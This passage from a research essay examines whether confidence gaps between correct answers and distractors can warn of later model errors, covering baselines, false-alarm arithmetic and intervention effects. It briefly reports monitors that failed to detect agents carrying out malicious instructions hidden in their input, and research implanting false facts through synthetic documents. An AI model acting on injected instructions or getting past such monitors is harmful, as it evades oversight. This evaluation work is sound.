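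Other work addresses related problems. *PredictaBoard* (2025) evaluates "assessors", programs that learn from a model's past results to predict whether that same model, rather than its successor, will succeed on a new question. *What Will My Model Forget?* (2024) sets the task of predicting which correct answers a model will lose when further training fixes a given error, which is closer to the forecast a developer needs. Wu and Lo forecast the accuracy of larger models, but from groups of questions, because results on single questions were too noisy. None of these studies uses the gap between the correct answer and a distractor to predict which questions an unseen later or larger model will get wrong.

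Random variation in models' answers makes it hard to test whether gaps forecast later errors. *Temporal Sampling for Forgotten Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) tested models at eight checkpoints during further training. Depending on the model and benchmark, between 6.4% and 56.1% of questions had a correct answer at some checkpoint but a wrong one at the end. Not all of this is forgetting, since a model with a constant 25% chance of answering a question correctly would show the same pattern 65% of the time. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) counts the questions that change from right to wrong and corrects the count for guessing. The corrected count would be a good outcome measure for a test of the gap.

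### The comparison a forecast needs

A test of the confidence gap should check whether it predicts later errors better than measurements that are easier to obtain.

| Early measurement | What it can predict without the gap |
|---|---|
| Accuracy on the question | Errors that persist from one model to the next |
| Difficulty, estimated from other models | Questions that most models get wrong |
| Probability of the correct answer alone | Questions on which the model is still far from the answer |

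Early accuracy is a strong baseline for predicting later errors. Suppose, in an invented test of 1,000 questions, that a small model gets 400 wrong and a large one gets 200 wrong, 180 of them among the same 400. Predicting that the large model will repeat the small one's errors gives an AUROC of 0.81 but misses all 20 new errors. The sign of the gap between the correct answer and the strongest distractor would give the same score, because it only shows whether the small model is right. The fair test is to check whether, among the 600 questions the small model got right, those with narrow or shrinking gaps include most of the 20 new errors.

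The tester should choose the distractors, wordings and prediction rule before looking at the later model, then try the rule on a model that wasn't used to set it, first with the three simpler measurements and then with the gap added. Recording each answer's probability separately would also show whether the gap loses useful information, because equal gaps can leave the probabilities very different amounts of room to rise.

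Predicting which wrong answer a later model will choose needs its own baseline, which could be the small model's most likely wrong answer or the one people choose most often. The prediction should count as correct only if the later model chooses the predicted answer under several wordings of the question.

Even a perfect method could not forecast every error, because two training runs that differ only in their random seed will disagree on some questions. Magnusson and colleagues trained each of their largest models three times, so a tester could measure how often the runs share an error before judging any forecast. They have released their models, and EleutherAI has released the Pythia checkpoints, so a first test would need no new training. The largest models have only 1 billion parameters in the first set and 12 billion in the second, so a positive result would still need checking on larger,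 instruction-tuned models.

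## Testing the gap as an alarm

Even if small gaps precede later errors, a developer who wants an alarm needs a rule, such as "flag every question with a gap below +0.5", and an action to take when the rule flags a question. A test of the alarm should show whether the flags come early enough, how many are false, and whether the action reduces errors.

### Detecting an error and warning of one

A warning must come before an error, but an overall score can also reflect how well a system detects errors that have already happened. In *Detection Is Not Early Warning*, De Negri, Sartori and colleagues (2026) cite Kamran and colleagues' study of the Epic Sepsis Model, which hospitals use to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The model's AUROC was 0.87 over all its predictions, but 0.62 over those made before patients met the criteria for sepsis and 0.47 over those made before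 clinicians had ordered the first relevant test or treatment. The overall score was probably high partly because the model reacted to what clinicians already suspected.

The confidence gap can mislead in the same way. A negative gap means the model is more confident in the strongest distractor than in the correct answer, so it is normally already making the error. An early warning has to come from a gap that is still positive, or from a related question.

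### What to fix before the test

The tester should make six decisions before looking at any results. The table gives an invented example for each.

| Decision | Example for a gap-based alarm |
|---|---|
| Failure | The model names the same wrong city as a capital in at least four of six wordings |
| Onset | The first version of the model that does this |
| Threshold | A gap below +0.5 in an earlier version |
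| Useful lead time | At least one version, so that the developer can change the training data |
| Tolerable false-alarm rate | 5% of the questions that stay correct |
| Action | A reviewer checks the question, and the developer then adds training documents |

The unit of lead time depends on the failure. For a false statement in free writing, the onset is the token where the statement begins, so lead time is measured in tokens. A warning two tokens ahead might be enough for software that can stop the model, but not for a human reviewer.

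A tester can set a limit on missed errors instead of false alarms if a miss would do more harm. Either way, the tester must set the limit before seeing the results, because picking the threshold afterward can make almost any signal look useful.

### A test of warnings during writing

De Negri and colleagues built a test called PREWARN on similar principles. They studied repetitive degeneration, in which a model gets stuck in a loop of repeated text until it reaches its length limit. The onset is the first token of the first loop, before a reader can tell that the text will repeat.

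The researchers gave 3,630 prompts to three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and sampled ten responses to each prompt, with a limit of 4,096 tokens per response. Claude Sonnet 5 checked the responses that reached the limit for loops and quoted the start of each loop. Human reviewers then checked these judgements in the test sets. They confirmed 97% to 99% of the loops but changed the marked start in 8% to 26% of the confirmed cases, depending on the model. On test prompts from the same sources as the training prompts, 3.2% to 8.6% of responses contained a loop.

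Six of the signals needed no training. One used the response's length, three measured repetition in the text, and two measured the model's confidence over recent tokens. The confidence signals raised an alarm when confidence was high, because a model in a loop assigns very high probability to its next token. The researchers also trained probes on the models' activations to flag tokens starting 256 tokens before a loop begins.

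For each signal, they chose the lowest threshold that raised an alarm on no more than a fixed share of loop-free validation responses, then applied it unchanged to the test responses. The table compares one confidence signal, token entropy, with a probe that left the model unchanged. The percentages combine two reported rates and count all loops, including those that raised no alarm.

| Model | Signal | AUROC | Warned before onset, 1% false-alarm limit | Warned before onset, 5% limit | Median first alarm, 5% limit |
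|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus-8B | Entropy | 0.997 | 2% | 11% | 536 tokens late |
| Apertus-8B | Probe | 0.999 | 42% | 66% | 172 tokens early |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Entropy | 0.966 | 3% | 10% | 964 tokens late |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Probe | 0.999 | 18% | 59% | 137 tokens early |
| Mistral-7B | Entropy | 0.993 | 2% | 7% | 496 tokens late |
| Mistral-7B | Probe | 0.992 | 7% | 26% | 108 tokens late |

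On Apertus and Mistral, entropy had an AUROC above 0.99 but warned of only about 2% of loops at the stricter limit. At the looser limit it did little better than random alarms, which would have come before 6% to 10% of loops. The other confidence signal, the log-probability of each written token, did about as badly. The probes warned of most loops in two of the three models at the looser limit. A signal with a very high AUROC can therefore give fairly good warning or be nearly useless.

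AUROC doesn't reflect this difference because it is calculated from each response's highest token score, regardless of where that token appears. A rule that flags only the last token of any response that reaches the length limit had an AUROC of at least 0.998 on every model, even though its alarm always comes too late to warn of anything. In another check on Apertus, the researchers kept each response's highest score and either deleted or shuffled the rest. AUROC was the same in both cases, but the share of first alarms that came before the onset was 1% to 2% after deletion and 95% to 96% after shuffling.

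The probes' results also call for some caution. In Apertus and Llama, loops usually began after a healthy response would have ended, so a probe that only tracked length would sometimes seem to give a warning. On prompts from two sources left out of training, the Llama probe warned of only 20% of loops, down from 59%.

None of these signals compares a correct answer with a distractor, and a repetition loop is not a false belief, so we can't use the figures to estimate how well a confidence gap would work. A test of the confidence gap could still use the same design, particularly the annotated onset, the threshold fixed on separate data and the comparison with random alarms.

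### False alarms when errors are rare

Most of the questions an alarm flags can be sound even if it flags only a small share of all sound questions. Suppose, using invented figures, that 2% of 10,000 questions involve a systematic error, and that an alarm flags 80% of these and 5% of the rest. It would then flag 160 questions correctly and 490 wrongly.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
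| Systematic error | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| No systematic error | 490 | 9,310 | 9,800 |
| Total | 650 | 9,350 | 10,000 |

The positive predictive value is 160 ÷ 650, or about 25%, so three out of four alarms are false. The general formula is:

PPV = πs ÷ [πs + (1 − π)f]

Here π is the share of questions with an error, s is the share of errors caught, and f is the share of error-free questions flagged.

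When errors are this rare, reducing false alarms helps more than catching the remaining errors. If the alarm caught all 200 errors, its positive predictive value would rise only to 29%. If it wrongly flagged 1% of sound questions instead of 5%, the value would rise to 62%. Using the alarm where errors are common also helps. On topics where 20% of questions hide an error, the original alarm's positive predictive value would be 80%. Its AUROC could be the same in both settings, since AUROC doesn't depend on how common errors are.

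A positive predictive value of 25% may still be good enough for human review. Reviewers would find 160 errors by reading 650 questions, compared with about 13 in a random sample of the same size. But the alarm would be a poor basis for automatically changing the model's answers.

Repeated checks increase the number of false alarms. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, calculates that a 5% chance of a false alarm per check becomes a 40% chance of at least one over ten independent checks. If a developer ran the hypothetical alarm on ten checkpoints and reviewed every question flagged at least once, there would be about 3,930 false alarms and at most 200 true ones. The number of false alarms would probably be lower in practice, because neighbouring checkpoints have similar gaps and the checks are therefore not independent, but the tester should still set the false-alarm limit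 for the whole series of checks.

The same problem arises with students' answers. Imran and Bulathwela asked Gemma 4 26B to find misconceptions behind correct answers, using each student's short written explanation. The model caught 84% of the misconceptions and wrongly flagged 18% of the students whose reasoning was sound. In 1,000 submissions, about 16 would have a correct answer that hides a misconception, and 600 would have a correct answer with sound reasoning. The model would catch 13 of the 16 and wrongly flag 108 of the 600. The reported positive predictive value is 10.9%, or roughly eight false alarms for each real detection.

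*Catching The Correct Answer Trap*, a companion paper by Imran and Bulathwela (2026), reports that Gemini 3 Flash also caught 84% of hidden misconceptions but wrongly flagged only 6% of sound answers. It gives 4.3 false alarms per detection, which matches a 6% false-alarm rate applied to every student without a hidden misconception, including those who answered wrongly. Counting only students who answered correctly, as for Gemma, gives about 2.6. Either way, most alarms would be false.

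Both detection rates come from the same 61 cases, so the 95% interval runs from about 72% to 91%. Gemini's result also depended on the prompt. With the grading scheme used for Gemma, Gemini caught 70.5% of the hidden misconceptions and marked another 18% as needing clarification. Its false-alarm rate was 8.9%.

### A protocol for a gap-based alarm

No study seems to have tested a confidence gap under all of these conditions. A full test could work as follows:

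1. Write down the failure, onset, threshold rule, lead time, false-alarm limit and action. Check the answer key before measuring any gaps.
2. Divide the questions by topic. Keep all wordings of a question, and all questions about the same suspected misconception, in the same part.
3. Measure gaps in version 1 of a model and record errors in version 2. Use these results to choose the distractors and the threshold.
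4. Freeze every choice. Measure gaps in version 2 on new topics, leave out questions that version 2 already gets wrong, and record the errors in version 3.
5. Give simple baselines the same false-alarm limit. These should include random alarms, the probability of the correct answer alone, and each question's difficulty for other models.
6. Report the true alarms, false alarms, missed errors and lead times, with intervals.
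7. Act on a randomly chosen half of the alarms and compare the later errors in the two halves.

Dividing by topic prevents the tester from tuning the alarm to facts that reappear in the test. If one wording of a question about Australia's capital helps set the threshold, another wording is hardly a new test case. The student data carry a similar risk because most of the hidden misconceptions came from two questions. A detector that had learned those two questions might do well on new students' answers to them but fail on a third question.

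Gao shows that confirming with 95% confidence that a threshold keeps the false-alarm rate to 5% or less takes at least 59 independent cases without an error. If the true rate were 5%, the chance of no alarm in 59 such cases would be 0.95⁵⁹, or 4.8%. With only 59 cases, the threshold must therefore be strict enough to flag none of them. A 1% limit would need 299 cases. Six wordings of one question count as at most one independent case.

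Even a carefully set threshold can fail on new data. In one of Gao's experiments, monitors had to predict whether an AI agent would carry out a malicious instruction hidden in its input. One probe had an AUROC of 0.92, but at a threshold meant for 5% false alarms, it detected none of the 38 cases in which the agent carried out the instruction. Two other monitors, with thresholds set for 10% false alarms, had false-alarm rates of 18.7% and 20.0%. The test was small, with fewer than the 40 unsafe cases Gao had planned for, but it is a good reason to measure the false-alarm rate again on later models and new topics.

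Confidence intervals should also account for related questions. In the invented example, 160 true alarms out of 650 give a 95% interval of about 21% to 28% if the alarms are independent. If they come in groups of ten that are all true or all false, there are effectively only 65 observations, and the interval widens to about 16% to 36%. Resampling whole topics instead of single questions accounts for this grouping.

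The tester should also report the positive predictive value for several ranges of the gap, since stronger alarms may be correct more often. In *Outlier detection for patient monitoring and alerting* (2026), clinical reviewers judged 25% of the lowest-scoring hospital alerts to be true, compared with 66% of the highest-scoring ones. A developer who found a similar pattern could review the most negative or fastest-falling gaps first.

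### Checking that the response helps

Acting on an accurate alarm can make results worse. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) trained a small model that predicted when an AI agent would fail its task, with an AUROC of 0.94. When the predicted chance of failure passed 60%, the system either undid the agent's last action or showed it a warning. On HotPotQA, these interruptions cut the success rate of one agent, MiniMax-M2.1, from 64% to 35–39%. Another agent's success rate fell by 0 to 4 percentage points.

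The effect on the success rate depends on three quantities:

change in success = pr − (1 − p)d

Here p is the failure rate without intervention, r is the share of failures that the intervention fixes, and d is the share of successes that it breaks. Intervention helps only if p is greater than d ÷ (r + d). A tester can apply the same rule to flagged questions alone, where p is the positive predictive value. If that value is 25%, r must be more than three times d for the intervention to help.

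Vasudev and colleagues recommend estimating these quantities in a pilot with about 50 tasks. In a simulated household, their pilot gave a failure rate of 89%, with r at about 12% and d at about 56%. These values put the break-even failure rate at 82%, so they expected a small benefit. In the full test of 202 tasks, the best method whose gain was statistically significant raised success from 5.8% to 8.6%. The estimate of d is rough because an agent with an 11% success rate completes only about five of 50 tasks.

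False alarms are easier to tolerate when the response to an alarm is mild. Imran and Bulathwela suggest that an automated tutor should respond to a flag by asking a follow-up question, because explaining their reasoning helps even students who understand the subject. They generated such questions for seven cases but did not try them with students. A developer could also respond to a small gap by asking the model related questions before changing it.

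### Improving the gap without removing the misconception

Training a model on the correct answer to a flagged question can silence the alarm without correcting the misconception. Suppose a model favours Sydney as the capital of Australia, and a developer trains it on the sentence "The capital of Australia is Canberra" until the gap is strongly positive. The model may have learned only to complete that sentence, and may still place the capital in New South Wales.

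Training that lowers the probability of one distractor can also shift the error to another. If the model ends up giving Canberra 0.30, Sydney 0.05 and Melbourne 0.60, the gap between Canberra and Sydney has improved to +1.79, but the model's top answer is Melbourne, which is still wrong.

Research on model editing, which changes selected facts in a trained model, shows how far teacher-forced scores can diverge from performance in ordinary use. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) edited models to correct their wrong answers. The edits succeeded about 96% of the time on the usual tests, which use teacher forcing, but only 38.5% of the time on average when the models answered freely.

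The researchers traced the difference for one method, a form of fine-tuning applied to Llama-3-8B, by making the test more realistic one step at a time.

| Test condition | Score |
|---|---|
| Teacher forcing, question only | 100% |
| Instructions added to the prompt | 93.7% |
| Model writes its own tokens, cut to the length of the correct answer | 80.0% |
| A language model judges whether the whole answer is correct | 75.1% |
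| Model continues until it stops by itself | 52.8% |

The last step caused the largest drop. Edited models often gave the right answer and then continued with repetition or a false statement. A test of the answer's tokens alone cannot detect this, and neither can a confidence gap measured by teacher forcing. The size of the drop may not apply to confidence gaps or to current models, because these tests measured matching tokens rather than gaps to distractors and used models from 2023 and 2024.

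Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, offer better tests of how deeply a change affects a model. They implanted false facts in Llama 3.3 70B, such as the claim that bakers usually bake cakes at 450 °F (the usual temperature is 350 °F). They gave the model tasks that depended on the false fact without mentioning it, such as writing code for a smart oven, and challenged its answers in a debate. They also used probes to check whether the model represented the false claim as it represents true ones.

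Edits to selected parts of the model mostly failed these tests. Training on 40,000 varied synthetic documents often passed them, except when the new fact contradicted basic knowledge. Replacing a misconception with the truth may be easier or harder than implanting a falsehood, but the results suggest that varied documents are a better remedy than repeating the monitored question.

A correction can also damage other knowledge. *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating* (2026) examines which of the facts a model already gets right are most vulnerable when developers update others. *RippleBench* (Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues, 2025) tests models that have been made to unlearn a topic, using questions increasingly distant from it in meaning. With all eight unlearning methods, accuracy fell most near the topic and less further away. A developer correcting a model's answer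 about Australia's capital could use the same design, with questions about Australian cities first, then other capitals, then unrelated geography.

The developer should therefore keep a second set of questions about each suspected misconception and never use it for training or for choosing a remedy. If the gap improves on the monitored questions but the model makes as many errors as before on the second set, the misconception is probably still there, and the alarm will no longer flag it.
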